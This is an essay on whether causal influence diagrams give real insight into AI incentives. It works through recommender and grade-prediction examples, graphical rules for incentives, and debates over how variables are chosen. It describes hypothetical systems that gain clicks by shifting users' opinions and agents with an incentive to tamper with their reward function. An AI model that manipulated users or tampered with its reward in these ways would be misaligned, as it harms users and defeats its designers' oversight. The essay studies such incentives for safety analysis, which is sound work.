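# Do Causal Influence Diagrams Yield Insight or Restate Modelling Assumptions?

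## What a causal influence diagram is and what the dispute is about

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It has a node for each thing an agent chooses, a node for whatever the agent's designers train it to maximise, and nodes for the parts of the world in between. The arrows run from causes to effects. AI safety researchers draw these diagrams to work out what an AI system has reason to find out and what it has reason to influence, ideally before training begins. They call these reasons the system's incentives.

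Critics of causal influence diagrams think an analyst gets out of a diagram only the assumptions she put into it. Defenders reply that most of the benefit comes from putting those assumptions where other people can see them. Judging between the two views requires knowing what goes into a diagram, which a single example is enough to show.

### A recommender, drawn

The example comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). An algorithm picks a series of posts to show a user, and its designers train it to maximise clicks. They want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests, without using polarising posts to change the user so that clicks are easier to get. The paper's diagram has five nodes and six arrows.

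| Node | Type | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Original user opinions | chance | none |
| Model of user opinions | chance | from original user opinions |
| Posts to show | decision | from model of user opinions (an information link) |
| Influenced user opinions | chance | from original user opinions; from posts to show |
| Clicks | utility | from posts to show; from influenced user opinions |

A decision node, usually drawn as a square, stands for what the agent chooses. A utility node, often a diamond, stands for what the agent's designers train it to maximise. Every other variable is a chance node. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence. For example, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what information the agent has when it chooses. The recommender has access to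 its own model of the user but no direct access to the user's opinions, so no arrow runs straight from "original user opinions" to "posts to show".

The user's opinions appear twice, before the posts and after them, because the arrows in a causal influence diagram may not form a loop. With a single node for opinions, the arrows would run from opinions to the model, from the model to the posts, and from the posts back to opinions. Splitting the node removes the loop, and is the first example of how much the person drawing the diagram has to decide.

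So far the diagram contains no quantities. To calculate anything, an analyst has to add a parameterisation, which is a choice of functions and probabilities that fix how each variable depends on its causes. The diagram and parameterisation together make a structural causal influence model. Everitt and colleagues define it as $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the graph, $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of outside factors that supply the randomness, $F$ contains a function for every node except the decision, and $P$ is a probability distribution over the outside factors. The decision node has no function in $F$ because the agent supplies one, its policy $\pi$, which is the rule it uses to get from what it knows to what it chooses. An optimal policy maximises the expected utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$.

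A smaller diagram with invented probabilities illustrates this. It has three nodes: the post (political or apolitical), the user's opinion afterwards (calm or heated) and the click. An apolitical post leaves the user calm, and a calm user clicks on it with probability 0.3. A political post is equally likely to leave the user calm or heated. Calm users click on political posts with probability 0.2 and heated users with probability 0.6. The political post therefore gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 clicks on average, more than the apolitical post's 0.3, so the optimal policy is to show it. If political posts heated up only one user in ten, they would get 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 clicks on average. The optimal policy would then be to show the apolitical post, even though the diagram's nodes and arrows are the same.

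Causal models use interventions to test whether the recommender in the first case gets its clicks by changing the user's opinion, or whether the political post would have done as well anyway. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. (A soft intervention instead gives the variable a new rule, as when the share of users who heat up fell from a half to a tenth.) If we show the political post but hold the user's opinion at calm, where an apolitical post would have left it, clicks fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Half of the political post's clicks therefore come from the changed opinion. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent's choice affects its utility through the variable, so influencing the variable can be a means to the agent's goal.

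An analyst with only the diagram does not have these figures and usually cannot get them, so she can draw only weaker conclusions. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one parameterisation of it produces that incentive, and the figures above are one such parameterisation for the three-node version. The five-node diagram likewise admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced user opinions. She can determine this from the arrows with a graphical rule and no arithmetic, but she cannot use the rule to determine whether the incentive is strong or negligible.

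### From advising people to predicting machines

Influence diagrams began as an aid for human decision-makers. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date their invention to the mid-1970s and describe them as a replacement for awkward decision trees, which branch at every choice and chance event. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, credits the first full description to work that Howard and Matheson did, partly with colleagues, between 1976 and 1984.

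The diagrams became popular in decision analysis but much less so in computer science. Judea Pearl, whose work on probability and causation the method also draws on, attributed this in *Influence Diagrams* to the lack of a formal basis. At first, no one had specified how the diagrams encoded independence between variables or how to compute with them efficiently. Bayesian networks had both features by definition, and research focused on them instead. Pearl's later causal models gave the arrows a stricter meaning, which Carey (2024) illustrates in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* with a sprinkler and a lawn. Given healthy grass, the chance that the sprinkler is on is 90%. An arrow in either direction between sprinkler and grass could summarise the statistics equally well. But if someone plants healthy grass by hand, the chance that the sprinkler is on stays at its usual 50%, and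 only an arrow from sprinkler to grass is consistent with this.

Shachter and Heckerman, in *Why did they do that?*, agree with Pearl that decision-makers need causal reasoning, and add that they also need to identify their alternatives and express their preferences. Decision nodes represent the alternatives, and utility nodes represent the preferences. A causal influence diagram adds both kinds of node to a causal graph and requires every arrow to be causal. In most of the older literature, only arrows downstream of the decision had to be causal.

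The turn towards AI came in 2019 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a January talk in Cambridge, *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt (2019) proposed reading the incentives of machine-learning systems directly from the graph. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) gave the full treatment that September in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, where they analysed a system that recommends how much a person should eat. Its goal is the person's fitness, which depends on physical activity, but it can observe only the step count from a fitness tracker. According to their analysis, the system would do better if it knew the person's physical activity, and the step count is useful as a proxy for that activity. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count would add nothing.

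By 2021 the group could describe its work as inverting the traditional use of the diagrams, from helping people decide to helping predict what trained systems do. This changes what it means for a diagram to be wrong. In Shachter's version, a diagram may include a dark oval for everything the decision-maker already believes, which the analyst may label with the decision-maker's name and the date. The diagram records one person's view of her own problem, and if she disagrees with an arrow she can have it redrawn. The arrows in the recommender diagram are instead an outsider's beliefs about an algorithm and its users, and the prediction depends on those beliefs being true. It also depends on training having produced something close to an optimal policy, an assumption that no arrow represents.

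The diagrams have since spread beyond the group that introduced them. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw a diagram of their task before they act and revise it as they go. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to state mathematically the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### What the two sides are arguing about

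The sceptic's strongest case is that the conclusion is settled once the diagram is drawn. The recommender analysis warns that the system may gain by shifting its users' opinions. To reach that warning, someone had to draw a node for influenced opinions, an arrow into it from the posts and an arrow from it to the clicks, and nobody would draw these without already suspecting that a recommender might get clicks by shifting opinions. An analyst without that suspicion would have left out the node, followed the same rules just as carefully and found nothing wrong. The skill that mattered was knowing what to draw, and the mathematics doesn't help with that. The sceptic can add that each node stands for a complicated process, that most of what one would want to know about an AI system is inside the nodes, and that a reader who needs a page of text to understand a diagram could have made do with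 the text.

The defender can grant nearly all of this, since the conclusion of any valid argument depends on its assumptions. The defender's claim is that assumptions about AI systems are easier to find in a diagram than in prose. A sentence such as "the system will learn to please the user" leaves open whether the system's choices can change what pleases the user, so two readers can agree with it while picturing different systems. A diagram must either include or omit an arrow from the posts to the opinions, and anyone who thinks the author got it wrong can point to the place. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) made this claim on a larger scale by redrawing the leading proposals for building safe, highly capable AI in one notation, so that readers could compare what each proposal optimises and assumes.

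Shachter gives an example from business that favours the defender. From 1956, the accepted model of bidding for contracts wrongly assumed that once a company knows its own bid, its rivals' bids give it no further information about what the contract is worth. In fact, a company that outbids everyone else has probably overestimated the value. The error remained in the equations until 1971, by which time it had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on leases along the Gulf Coast. When the model is drawn as a network, the assumption is visible in how the arrows connect the bids to the value. This makes it plausible that a drawing would have exposed the error sooner, but the people who found it did so by studying bidding patterns, and the mistaken and corrected networks were compared only in hindsight.

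Part of the reason the argument tends to go round in circles is that it runs together three questions with quite different answers.

A sceptic who says that a causal influence diagram already settles a conclusion has conceded that the conclusion follows from the diagram, which is a matter of proof. But a conclusion can follow from a diagram without being obvious. Everitt and colleagues point out that a rule specialists published in 1999 for spotting useful observations, taken literally, gives the wrong answer on a small diagram of a system that predicts students' grades.

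No theorem about diagrams can establish that a diagram represents a particular system correctly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst must know the causal relationships beforehand, though they add that many of them follow from how the designers built the agent. In the recommender, this is true of some arrows but not others. The engineers know that the algorithm uses its model of the user because they built it that way, but they can't establish from the code that posts change people's opinions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the same research programme, says in its abstract that "often the causal model is just assumed by the modeler without much justification", and that modelling failures can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. The group's public announcement, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), presents the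 problem as an open question, then offers a method for testing by experiment which parts of a system are agents. According to zac_kenton (2022), in a forum post about the paper, also titled *Discovering Agents*, the concern arose from a specific example. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had questioned the reliability of the approach in 2019 because a reasonable-looking diagram of one common training design led to the wrong conclusion about what the system was trying to influence.

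Part of the dispute is whether people learn anything by making a diagram. They may learn nothing from a correct diagram if they already knew its conclusion, and they can learn a good deal from a wrong one if a colleague asks about a missing arrow. Everitt defends the work on this ground in a comment under zac_kenton's post, where he says its primary value is "conceptual clarification" and calls it almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms for finding the causes exist. This is a more modest claim than that the diagrams predict what trained systems will do, but it is harder to test, because people are poor judges of whether a picture clarified their thinking or only made them feel that it had. Carey, who helped to develop the method, thinks it has succeeded at organising scattered safety problems but has at most partly succeeded at shaping real systems, with only a handful of practical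 experiments by 2024. He advises starting from a safety problem and using the diagrams where they help, rather than developing new incentive concepts and then looking for applications.

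## How the graphical rules turn a drawing into a conclusion

An analyst who has drawn a causal influence diagram can ask four questions about a variable in it. Would the agent do better if it knew the variable before choosing? Does its best choice change when the variable changes? Would it do better if it could set the variable itself? Does its choice affect its utility through the variable? Everitt and colleagues formally defined each question and, for each definition, proved a rule that the analyst can apply to the arrows alone, without knowing any probabilities. The rules assume an agent that behaves optimally and makes a single decision.

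Besides the recommender, the main example is a system that predicts applicants' grades for a university. One chain of arrows runs race → high school → education → grade → accuracy. The decision is the predicted grade, and it has an arrow to accuracy, the utility node. The system observes the applicant's high school and gender, so an information link runs from each to the decision. Gender has no other arrows. All of this is stipulated for an imaginary group of students. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the system to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender.

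### Which observations are worth having

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before choosing. Write $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model $\mathcal{M}$. Then $X$ has value of information when

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}),$$

where the two models differ only in whether an information link runs from $X$ to the decision $D$. Carey gives the example of an agent that earns 1 for calling a fair coin correctly and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin first raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1. The definition leaves out variables downstream of the decision, because a link from one of those would create a loop.

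To check for value of information without numbers, the analyst has to work out whether observing $X$ could give the agent information about its utility that its other observations don't. The test for this, called d-separation, treats the arrows as routes along which information can travel in either direction. Whether information can pass through a variable on a route depends on how the arrows meet there.

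- In a chain, such as race → high school → education, information passes until someone knows the middle variable. Race is a clue to an applicant's education, but it is no help to someone who already knows her school.
- In a fork, such as predicted grade ← high school → education, the same holds. The prediction and the education go together because both depend on the school, and the connection disappears for someone who knows the school.
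- In a collider, such as predicted grade → accuracy ← grade, the reverse holds. Information passes only if someone knows the middle variable or something downstream of it. If you learn that a prediction was accurate, the prediction tells you the grade.

A route is also closed if the variable at either end of it is already known. A set of known variables d-separates $X$ from $Y$ if it closes every route between them, and in that case $X$ adds nothing about $Y$ under any parameterisation. The rule is that a diagram admits value of information for $X$ exactly when, with the link from $X$ to $D$ in place,

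$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Here $\not\perp$ means "is not d-separated from", $U^D$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision, and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is the set of variables the agent observes.

In the grade example, high school passes the test because the route through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender fails because its routes to accuracy are closed. One route runs through the predicted grade and closes there, because the predicted grade is the system's own decision and is therefore already known. Another runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, and then through education to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this route, so knowing it leaves the route open at that point, but the route closes at high school, which the system observes. Race fails for the same reason.

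### Which changes the agent responds to

Race can still affect the predictions. An applicant of a different race might have gone to a different school, and the system would then have predicted a different grade. This kind of effect is described by the response incentive. A policy responds to $X$ if, for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the outside factors, an intervention that sets $X$ to some value $x$ changes the decision, so that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$.

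The graphical rule for response incentives starts by deleting every information link that fails the test for usefulness, which leaves the diagram's minimal reduction. A response incentive on $X$ is possible exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from $X$ to the decision. Deleting the links is justified because there is always an optimal policy that ignores the useless observations, so if a variable reaches the decision only through them, not every optimal policy responds to it.

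In the grade example, the analyst deletes the link from gender. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. Everitt and colleagues connect this to counterfactual fairness, the requirement that changing a person's race or gender would not change the decision about them. They prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. An older rule considered only whether an attribute was upstream of the decision, so it treated race and gender alike. The newer rule distinguishes them because a predictor could be unfair by gender but would gain no accuracy from it.

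The analyst can remove the response incentive on race by withholding the applicant's high school from the system. Race then gains value of information, because the system no longer observes anything that blocks the path from race to accuracy. If the system later gets another input that correlates with race, the unfairness may return.

### What the agent would gain by controlling

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how the variable behaves:

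$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}],$$

where $g^X$ is any new rule for $X$ that uses the same inputs as the old one. A diagram admits value of control for $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

The value of controlling a variable differs from the value of information about it, as Everitt and colleagues showed in 2019 with their fitness-tracker example. Dirty gym clothes are evidence that the user has exercised, so the system could benefit from observing them, but dirtying the clothes some other way wouldn't make anyone fitter. The tracker designer's skill is the opposite case. A better designer would have made a better tracker, but once the system knows exactly how the tracker works, it gains nothing from learning about the designer.

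Value of control has an obvious weakness as a guide to what an agent will try to do, because it covers things the agent cannot affect. In the recommender diagram, every variable except the decision admits value of control, including the opinions users held before the system showed them anything. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, by this standard, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it had no way to make that happen.

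The instrumental control incentive restricts attention to the influence that the agent has through its own decision. The definition compares two scenarios. In one, the agent follows an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and collects the utility $U$. In the other, it makes the same decision, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under some alternative decision $d$. The utility in the second scenario is written $U_{X_d}$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some alternative $d$ and some set of observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$ give

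$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

The graphical rule is that the diagram must have a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$.

Applied to the grade diagram, the four rules give the results below, where "yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
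|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |

The last column is all "no" because a prediction affects only its own accuracy in this diagram. If applicants saw their predicted grades and worked less hard as a result, the diagram would need another arrow, and the column would change.

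### One diagram, three sets of numbers

The three-node recommender from earlier shows how much the word "admits" leaves open. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a political post ($D=1$) always leaves the user heated ($O=1$) and an apolitical post ($D=0$) always leaves the user calm ($O=0$). Let $f(D,O)$ be the click rate for each combination of post and opinion. All three columns use the same diagram.

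| | Shifting pays | Opinion is irrelevant | Shifting costs too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f(0,0)$: apolitical post, calm user | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f(0,1)$: apolitical post, heated user | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $f(1,0)$: political post, calm user | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $f(1,1)$: political post, heated user | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best post | political | apolitical | apolitical |
| Clicks from the best post | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
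| Clicks from the same post, with the opinion the other post would produce | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Instrumental control incentive on opinion | yes | no | yes |
| Value of control over opinion | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If shifting users' opinions increases clicks, the recommender makes those opinions more heated, which is the behaviour the designers feared. The incentive disappears if opinion has no effect on clicks, even though the diagram still contains the path through opinion.

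In the last column, there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion under the definition, even though the best policy leaves every user calm. The recommender would get 0.6 clicks if it could show an apolitical post to a heated user, but only political posts heat users, and political posts are unpopular. The definition still counts this as an incentive because it requires only that the two utilities differ, in either direction. An instrumental control incentive therefore doesn't imply that the agent will change the variable from what it would otherwise have been.

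The value-of-control row shows that a variable can have an instrumental control incentive but no value of control. When shifting opinion increases clicks, the recommender already gets the highest of the four click rates. It relies on its existing control over opinion to do this, but extra control would not raise the rate further.

Later work on intention comes closer to separating the first column from the last. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to collect the money. If his neighbour's car burns too, that is a side effect, because a guarantee that the car would burn anyway gives him no reason to spare the garage. Carey adds a reverse test, under which an agent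 intends to influence a variable if its best policy would do no better than some worse policy after losing its influence on that variable. When shifting opinion is worthwhile, the political post would fall to 0.4 clicks without that influence, below the 0.5 that the apolitical post earns, so the recommender passes the test. When shifting is not worthwhile, the apolitical post would rise to 0.6, so the recommender fails. But Ward and colleagues proved that their notion of intention has the same graphical rule as the instrumental control incentive, and Carey proved the same for the reverse test, so nobody can distinguish the cases using the diagram alone.

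A decision can influence a variable even without an instrumental control incentive. If we swap the click rates in the column where opinion is irrelevant, so that political posts get 0.5 and apolitical posts 0.4, the best policy heats every user purely as a side effect. Carey covers such cases with a separate concept, the impact incentive, whose rule requires only that the variable and some utility node both lie downstream of the decision.

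### What a "yes" and a "no" are worth

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four of their rules are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. A rule is sound if, whenever it excludes an incentive from a diagram, no parameterisation of that diagram has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it doesn't exclude the incentive, at least one parameterisation has it.

If the graphical rules exclude an incentive and the arrows are right, no choice of numbers can produce it. A result that allows an incentive is much weaker, since it doesn't establish how strong the incentive is or even that it is present. The proof of completeness may use numbers that nobody would expect in practice.

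The graphical rules can overestimate incentives, because an incentive that a diagram permits may not actually be present. Everitt and colleagues conceded this in their 2019 paper and appealed to a 1995 theorem by Christopher Meek, which shows that two variables that are not d-separated are statistically dependent in almost all parameterisations. Someone who drew the probabilities at random would have zero chance of hitting an exception. Everitt and colleagues suggested that the theorem "could likely be adapted" to incentives, but five years later Carey still listed this as something to be established.

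The conjecture looks plausible for instrumental control incentives. In the small recommender, the incentive vanishes only if calm and heated users click on the best post at exactly the same rate, and random numbers would almost never match exactly. But the conjecture is false as it stands for value of information. Suppose a recommender can observe whether a user is young or old. Political posts get click rates of 0.7 from old users and 0.6 from young ones, while apolitical posts get 0.3 and 0.2. The best policy is to show everyone political posts, so observing age is worth nothing, although the diagram admits value of information for age. This stays true if each rate moves by as much as 0.1, so click rates drawn at random would give the same result fairly often. The example also rules out the conjecture for response incentives, since an optimal policy here can ignore age.

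Even where the conjecture holds, it would not help much with the practical question. If almost every parameterisation has an incentive, almost all of the information is in how strong the incentive is, which the analyst needs numbers to determine.

### More than one decision

Many AI systems make a sequence of decisions, and each added decision makes the deduction harder. Deleting one useless information link can make another useless, so the analyst has to repeat the test until no more links can be deleted. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves that this procedure is complete for soluble diagrams, in which the agent may forget something it once knew only if that knowledge no longer helps it choose. The result covers observations of chance nodes but not an agent's memory of its own earlier decisions. If an early decision affects both a later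 decision and the utility, the procedure classifies remembering it as useful, even though the agent gains nothing from the memory because it can settle on its early choice in advance.

In insoluble diagrams, the agent can forget things that still matter, or two decisions can serve the same goal with neither informed of the other. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) proved that some conditions of a proposed rule for these diagrams are necessary, but left open whether the others are.

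For the other incentives, the definitions become ambiguous, because an incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at another. Carey's example is an agent opening a combination lock whose code is 9-9. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it enters 9 first, but not if it enters 8 first, because the second digit then makes no difference. Carey distinguishes four versions of each incentive, depending on whether it must hold for all policies or only some, and whether only optimal policies count. An analyst can still use the single-decision rules to exclude all four versions by treating every other decision as a chance node.

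### How much the deduction adds

The sceptic is largely right that the rule for instrumental control incentives is trivial. Anyone who drew an arrow from posts to opinions and another from opinions to clicks has already applied the rule in her head.

The proof of the rule is short as well. If the path is missing, either the decision cannot change the variable or the variable cannot change the utility, so there is no incentive. If the path exists, there is an incentive in a model where every variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else is fixed at 0. The agent gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1, but would get 0 if the variable took the value it has when the agent chooses 0. Finding the right definition was harder. The group's 2019 paper used value of control, and the chess example led Carey and colleagues to replace it a year later. They improved the definition by noticing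 that the old one described some cases badly, which is closer to the sceptic's idea of modelling skill than to deduction.

Value of information is different, as the faulty rule from 1999 suggests. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tested whether $X$ is d-separated from the utility given everything the agent observes, including $X$ itself. Read literally, their rule tests whether the system would learn anything from the applicant's high school when it already knows the high school, which it never would. This could charitably be put down to notation, but Everitt and colleagues also found a gap in the argument. Nielsen and Jensen showed that the utility can depend statistically on $X$ and concluded that observing $X$ is useful. That doesn't follow, because $X$ might change the spread of outcomes without changing the average, or raise the payoff of every choice equally.

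Everitt and colleagues constructed a puzzle for any diagram in which their rule doesn't rule out a benefit from observing $X$. Each fork on the open route from $X$ to the utility is a fair coin, and at each collider the agent can see only whether the coins on either side match. The agent earns 1 for guessing the last coin correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrong. If it can observe $X$, it can work out each coin in turn, including the last. If it can't, any guess earns 0 on average.

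Routes like this also occur in realistic diagrams, and they are easy to miss. Suppose the university gives the grade predictor one more input, whether the applicant won a scholarship. Men get the scholarship whatever their education, but women get it only if their education was excellent. The analyst adds arrows from gender and from education to scholarship, and an information link from scholarship to the predicted grade. Gender still has no effect on grades. But scholarship is now a collider that the system observes, so the route gender → scholarship ← education → grade → accuracy is open. Gender is now useful to the predictor because a scholarship is good evidence about a woman's education but no evidence about a man's. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on gender that it previously excluded.

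A deduction can inform people even though its conclusion excludes no possibility that its premises left open, because people don't see all the consequences of what they believe. In the scholarship example, the analyst could have drawn every arrow correctly without realising that gender might help to predict grades. A statistician familiar with colliders might have noticed this without a diagram, but the rule is useful to everyone else. It also helps the statistician when a diagram has as many as thirty variables.

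## Choosing the variables and how finely to divide them

The graphical rules apply to whatever variables the analyst has drawn, but they don't help her decide which variables to draw or whether to represent a user's opinions as one node or twenty. A critic raised this problem in a 2019 comment on the forum post that presented *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, and Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied.

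### Boxes, bits, apples and oranges

The critic, whom Everitt addressed as Charlie, had two main objections. The first was that the contents of the boxes usually carry many more bits of information about an AI system than the connections between them do. A rough count supports this. If the order of the nodes is fixed, the five-node recommender diagram has ten possible arrows, each present or absent, so the arrows carry at most ten bits. In a thirty-node diagram, they carry at most 435. But a single box, the recommender's model of its users, might contain a neural network with millions of parameters.

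But an analyst rarely needs all those bits. If the rules exclude an incentive, she has her answer without looking inside any box. Charlie's objection is stronger when the rules allow an incentive, because nearly everything the analyst still wants to know is then inside the boxes.

Charlie's second objection was that people divide systems into variables in different ways, so two diagrams may not be comparable. The example was a pair of the paper's thirteen diagrams. Seven of the thirteen build on the Markov decision process, in which an agent acts, the world moves to a new state, the agent receives a reward for that state, and the cycle repeats. The other six show systems that answer questions.

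Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning belongs to the first group. A human and an AI system act in the same environment and pursue the same rewards, but only the human knows the rewards, so the system has to infer them from the human's actions. At each time step, the diagram has nodes for the state, the human's action, the system's action and the reward. One more node represents the human's preferences, which determine the rewards.

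Iterated amplification (in full, iterated distillation and amplification) belongs to the second group. It trains a system on questions too hard for an unaided user to check. Weaker systems answer simpler subquestions, the user combines their answers into a best guess, and a stronger system trains on that guess as though it were correct. The nodes follow these steps, representing the hard question, the subquestions, their answers, the combined guess, and the new system's answer and reward.

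Charlie was right about this pair of diagrams. Suppose a reader wants to know which proposal gives the AI system more reason to change what the human wants. The first diagram has a node for the human's preferences but no path to it from the system's actions, so the rule excludes an incentive. The second has no such node, so the rule can't be applied, and a hasty reader could easily mistake that for another finding of no incentive.

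Everitt replied that the proposals were not directly comparable even before anyone drew diagrams of them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a high-level idea, roughly that the system somehow infers preferences from actions, whereas iterated amplification has a fairly detailed training criterion. He added that drawing the diagrams is how one notices this difference.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete. The proposal's level of detail explains why the first diagram shows no inference algorithm, but not why the second has no node for the preferences of the user who combines the answers, since that user presumably has some. The paper also acknowledges that some choices were the authors' own. They could have drawn the weaker systems in iterated amplification as agents with their own decisions and goals, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight. Everitt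 told Charlie that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes.

The paper makes a better comparison between cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling, in which human feedback trains a model that then supplies the agent's rewards. It builds both diagrams on the same Markov decision process, so nodes with the same name represent the same things. In reward modelling, the human's preferences affect the rewards only through the feedback. The feedback also depends on what the agent has done, so a directed path runs from the agent's actions through the feedback to later rewards, and the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the preferences determine the rewards directly. Readers can see this difference at a glance only because the paper divides both systems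 into variables in the same way.

Everitt also defended causal diagrams on the grounds that they already have a precise meaning. He had once looked into diagrams of information flow, which Charlie had also tried, and was surprised by how hard it was to give them one. Charlie thought these were good points, but suggested that the paper was using its diagrams in a communicative or metaphorical way. If so, the paper makes little use of their precise meaning. That meaning is useful here, though, because it lets us calculate what happens to a conclusion when someone divides the same system into variables differently.

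### What recutting does to the instrumental control rule

Since the arrows cannot form a loop, the rule for instrumental control incentives amounts to two separate conditions on a variable $X$. There must be a directed path from the decision to $X$, and another from $X$ to a utility node.

Suppose the analyst drops a chance node $Z$ and draws an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects. A path that ran $A \to Z \to B$ now runs $A \to B$, and every arrow she has added replaces a path that ran through $Z$. A directed path therefore connects two of the remaining nodes exactly when one did before, so the rule's result for each of them is unchanged.

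The rule for value of information is less robust. If the analyst drops "high school" from the grade-prediction diagram, she has to connect race directly to both education and the predicted grade. The new arrow into the predicted grade is an information link, so the diagram now represents a system that observes each applicant's race, and value of information for race changes from "no" to "yes". Every entry in the instrumental control column is still "no". *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* gives another example of a node that should not be dropped. In reward modelling, pieces of feedback resemble one another because they all reflect the same person's preferences. Without the preferences node, the diagram does not account for that resemblance.

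**Merging two nodes.** A recommender might show posts that change users' political opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and on how much each user likes sport, but not on political opinions. The posts do not affect how much users like sport. The rule excludes an incentive on political opinions because no path leads from them to clicks, and it excludes one on how much users like sport because no path leads to it from the posts.

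Suppose an analyst merges the two variables into one node, "the user's state of mind". The posts affect this node and it affects the clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive. That incentive isn't real, because the posts change only the political half of the merged variable and the clicks depend only on the sporting half. By merging the nodes, the analyst left out the fact that the two halves are unrelated. If the posts change political opinions through users' anger, anger now also lies on a path to the clicks, and the diagram wrongly admits an incentive to control it too.

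Merging two nodes never removes a warning, because if either was on a path from decision to utility, the merged node is too. But it can make the warning too vague to use. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, introduces the method with a one-step decision process in which the action affects the state and the state determines the reward. The rule admits an incentive on the state, as expected, since the agent is supposed to change the state. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* divides the state into two nodes, one for the environment in general and one for the settings of the reward function. A physical machine computes that function, so the agent might be able to alter the settings. Both nodes are on paths from action to reward, but the coarser diagram combines them and so doesn't distinguish an incentive to do the task well from an incentive to tamper with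 the reward function.

Two nodes can't be merged if one affects the other through a third, because the merged node and the third would then form a loop. This rules out merging the recommender's two opinion nodes.

An analyst can split any arrow that runs straight from a decision to a utility node by putting a new variable $N$ in the middle, giving $D \to N \to U$. $N$ is then on a path from decision to utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on it, whatever $N$ represents. Between a post and a click, for example, she could insert the user's curiosity, their sense of having been insulted, or the movement of their thumb. She can always find such a variable, because every choice that affects a reward does so through intermediate steps.

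This applies even to the harmless grade predictor. If the analyst adds "the grade that the admissions officer reads" between the predicted grade and its accuracy, the instrumental control column gets its first "yes". The earlier "no"s were correct for the five variables in the table, but they did not rule out instrumental control incentives on variables outside it.

### The variable nobody named

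The effects of dropping a node and splitting an arrow together explain how a diagram can be accurate and still leave out what matters most. In the three-node recommender, half of the users who see a political post become heated. Dropping the opinion node leaves only the post and the click. Political posts still get 0.4 clicks on average and apolitical posts 0.3, so the best post is still the political one. The smaller model correctly predicts the result of showing any post to any number of users, and no record of posts and clicks, however long, would show that something was missing. But the warning about opinions is gone, and the analyst could not recover it by checking her arrows, because they are all correct.

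In the diagrams' defence, a direct arrow from a decision to a utility node prompts the analyst to ask what happens in between, and the analyst knows in advance that there is an answer. Going through the direct arrows one at a time seems sensible to me.

The question has too many answers. The rule treats the movement of a thumb and a lasting resentment of one's neighbours alike. To decide which of them to include as a node, the analyst must already know what can happen to people who read political posts, and which of those things would be bad.

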